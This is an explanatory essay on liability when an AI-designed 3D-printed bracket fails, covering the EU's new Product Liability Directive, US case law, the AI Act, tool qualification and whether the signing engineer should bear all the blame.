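In the European Union, the customer can claim against the company even if no one was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer liable if its defective product injures a person. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a bracket rated for 500 newtons that buckles at 450 is plainly defective.

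The company can't defend itself by blaming the algorithm, because "manufacturer" includes anyone who has a product designed and sells it under their own name. An error by a third party, such as the software maker, doesn't reduce what the company owes the customer, though the customer's own fault might. A warning label doesn't make a defective bracket safe.

A manufacturer has a defence to liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, even if the company didn't know it. Engineers have understood buckling since the eighteenth century, so the defence fails for the blade. A company might have a better chance with a printed lattice that failed in a way no researcher had described.

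The customer has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the company has to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A complete log, like the one Yu and colleagues kept for their wind foundation, could therefore help either side. It might record that somebody checked the design carefully, or that somebody dismissed the tool's warning about a thin section.

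The directive covers injured people and their private property, but not a machine that a business uses only for its work. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. If a fatigue crack breaks the bracket in its eleventh year, the customer has no claim under the directive, however bad the design was.

### Can the customer sue the software maker?

The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. It also covers makers of defective components, but a component has to be part of the product or connected to it, and the design tool is neither. To hold the tool's developer liable for a broken bracket, the customer would therefore have to show that the tool itself was defective and that the defect caused her injury. No court has yet ruled on such a claim under the new directive.

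The customer might do better by suing over the file. The directive also counts "digital manufacturing files" as products, meaning files with the information a machine needs to make an object automatically. The European Union gives the example of a defective CAD file for a 3D-printed object. Ordinary information isn't a product. The customer can therefore argue that the tool's developer supplied a defective product if the output goes straight to a printer, but that argument is much weaker if a machinist makes an equally dangerous bracket from a drawing of the same design.

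Even for a file, somebody has to decide who the producer is. A company that sells finished files online is clearly their producer. When an engineer enters the loads, runs the tool, edits the shape and exports the file, the engineer's employer has at least as good a claim to be the producer as the software maker.

If a court did treat the file as a component of the bracket, who pays could depend on why the part failed. A component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the product manufacturer's instructions. The blade buckled because the engineer's specification had no buckling limit, so the software maker could argue that it followed instructions. It couldn't argue that if a bug in its stress solver had caused the failure.

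The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, so a company that uses an academic's free optimisation code to design its bracket can't pass a claim about the bracket on to the academic under these rules.

### When the new rules start

The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the starting date by a day, so the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A bracket that went on sale before then remains subject to the old rules, which did not specify whether software was a product.

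Countries also have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In September 2026, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria still had only a ministerial draft when its consultation closed on 12 November.

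A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the customer may have to rely largely on the old law. The new laws will also differ between countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts already differed on the defence for undiscoverable defects and on how much evidence companies must disclose.

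### Licence terms and the position in the United States

Licences for professional design software usually require the user to verify the results. Autodesk's terms, for example, have long stated that its software is no substitute for the user's own judgement and testing. Such licences typically also limit how much the software maker has to pay if the product is faulty.

American courts have enforced these limits between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a contractor had submitted a bid almost $2 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. Washington State's supreme court upheld a licence clause that limited the contractor's claim to the price of the software. The bracket company could face the same limit if it tried to recover its losses from the software maker.

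The injured customer never agreed to the licence, and in the EU no contract can limit what a liable manufacturer owes her. But the licence may still determine who finally bears the loss, because the manufacturer might pay her in full and recover very little from the software maker.

US product liability is mostly state law. An injured person can sue over a defective design, and many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Generative tools may make that easier to prove. If a bracket buckled and the tool's records include a slightly heavier one that wouldn't have, the injured person's lawyer can present it as the alternative.

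American law hasn't settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the guide wasn't a product. It contrasted the guide with pilots' navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be more like the charts if it fails to do what it was designed for. A generative tool that reports a false safety factor resembles a faulty chart more than a book, but a court could disagree.

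### Does anyone regulate the tool itself?

The EU's AI Act hardly affects software that designs brackets. A trained generator or an AI agent probably counts as an AI system under the Act, while a conventional topology optimiser probably doesn't. But the strictest rules are for AI in listed uses, such as hiring, and for AI that performs a safety function in certain products. Designing a bracket isn't a listed use, and the design tool performs no safety function in the finished bracket. An AI system that stops a factory press when it detects a hand, however, would face special safety rules. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, likewise covers the finished machine and its safety components rather than the software that designed them.

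Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a recent package of amendments cut back the AI Act and delayed a core part of it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her argument is weak in the bracket's case, since the Act hardly covers the tool. But the customer already has a strong claim against the company. People whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't protect, such as a workshop owner whose machine the bracket destroys, have more to gain from a new law.

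Aviation regulators have gone further for some tools. Developers of airborne software may have to qualify the tools they use, according to Tan, with stricter requirements where a tool's error could do more harm. A tool needs qualification when it replaces a step and nobody verifies its output. For AI, EASA's 2024 concept paper separates systems that assist a person from those that work in a team with one, partly by how much authority the person keeps. If regulators applied the tool qualification rule to generated parts, a company could use almost any generator if it checked every bracket independently, but would have to prove the generator was reliable if it relied on the generator's own checks.

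### Should the person who signs carry all the blame?

Most professional bodies want the engineer who signs a design to keep full responsibility for it. The best argument for this is that otherwise nobody may be responsible. The State of Minnesota describes a building project, with no AI involved, in which one engineer took responsibility for the foundations and another for the precast concrete parts. Each had defined their duties in a common way, but no licensed engineer was in charge of the whole structure. The people involved fixed this quickly once someone noticed. With a generative tool, the engineer could assume that the software had checked for buckling, while the software maker assumed that the engineer would.

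Engineers have also lost their licences over details that other people proposed. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change to the hanging rods that doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineering firm approved the drawings without catching the problem. Two of the firm's engineers lost their Missouri licences. They argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but an appeals court rejected that argument in 1988. An engineer who approved the blade could expect a similar ruling.

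The opposing view is that the engineer who signs off on the design becomes a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Automation bias persists even after training, so a rule that tells engineers to be careful may mainly determine who gets punished.

Workload can make the problem worse. Suppose an independent analysis of a bracket takes six hours, and an employer expects 20 approvals a week. Analysing every bracket would take 120 hours. The engineer would still claim full responsible charge with each signature, but most of those claims would be false, and the employer would have caused this by setting the pace. An engineer can refuse to sign, and the NSPE opinion would support them. Refusing is harder for someone who could lose their job over it, and an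 engineer with no licence can't point to a rule that the employer is asking them to break.

How fair it is to blame the engineer also depends on what went wrong:

| Why the bracket failed | Who could have caught it | Could the company recover its costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody set a buckling limit | The engineer | Probably not, since the tool followed its instructions |
| The stress solver has a bug | The software maker, or an engineer using another program | Perhaps, if the licence allows it |
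| The surrogate is wrong about an unusual shape | The software maker, or an engineer who runs a full simulation | Perhaps, but the licence probably told the user to verify |
| The printed metal has a large pore | The printing firm or an inspector | Perhaps, from a printing firm that broke its contract |

The scapegoat argument is weak for the missing buckling limit, because the engineer wrote the specification and could easily have checked the result. It is much stronger for the surrogate, because the engineer can't see the training data and may not know that the tool used a surrogate. A full simulation would reveal the error, but the engineer needs a reason to run one, and only the software maker knows which shapes the surrogate handles badly.

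So it makes sense for the signer to remain responsible for the specification and the final check, and for the software maker to answer for errors in its evaluator and for failing to disclose where it is unreliable. The customer would still be compensated, because the company owes her the same amount however the others divide the blame. The main risk is that engineers would check less because the software maker is also responsible.

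NSPE would go further and hold people who develop or deploy AI that directly affects public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. As a society of licensed engineers, it has an interest in extending licensing. Licensing also suits an individual in charge of one project better than a large team whose software thousands of companies use for purposes the team never sees. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce, such as requiring the software maker to list, with every design, the types of failure the software did not check for. If that list included buckling, an engineer who approved the blade could not claim to have thought the software had checked for it.
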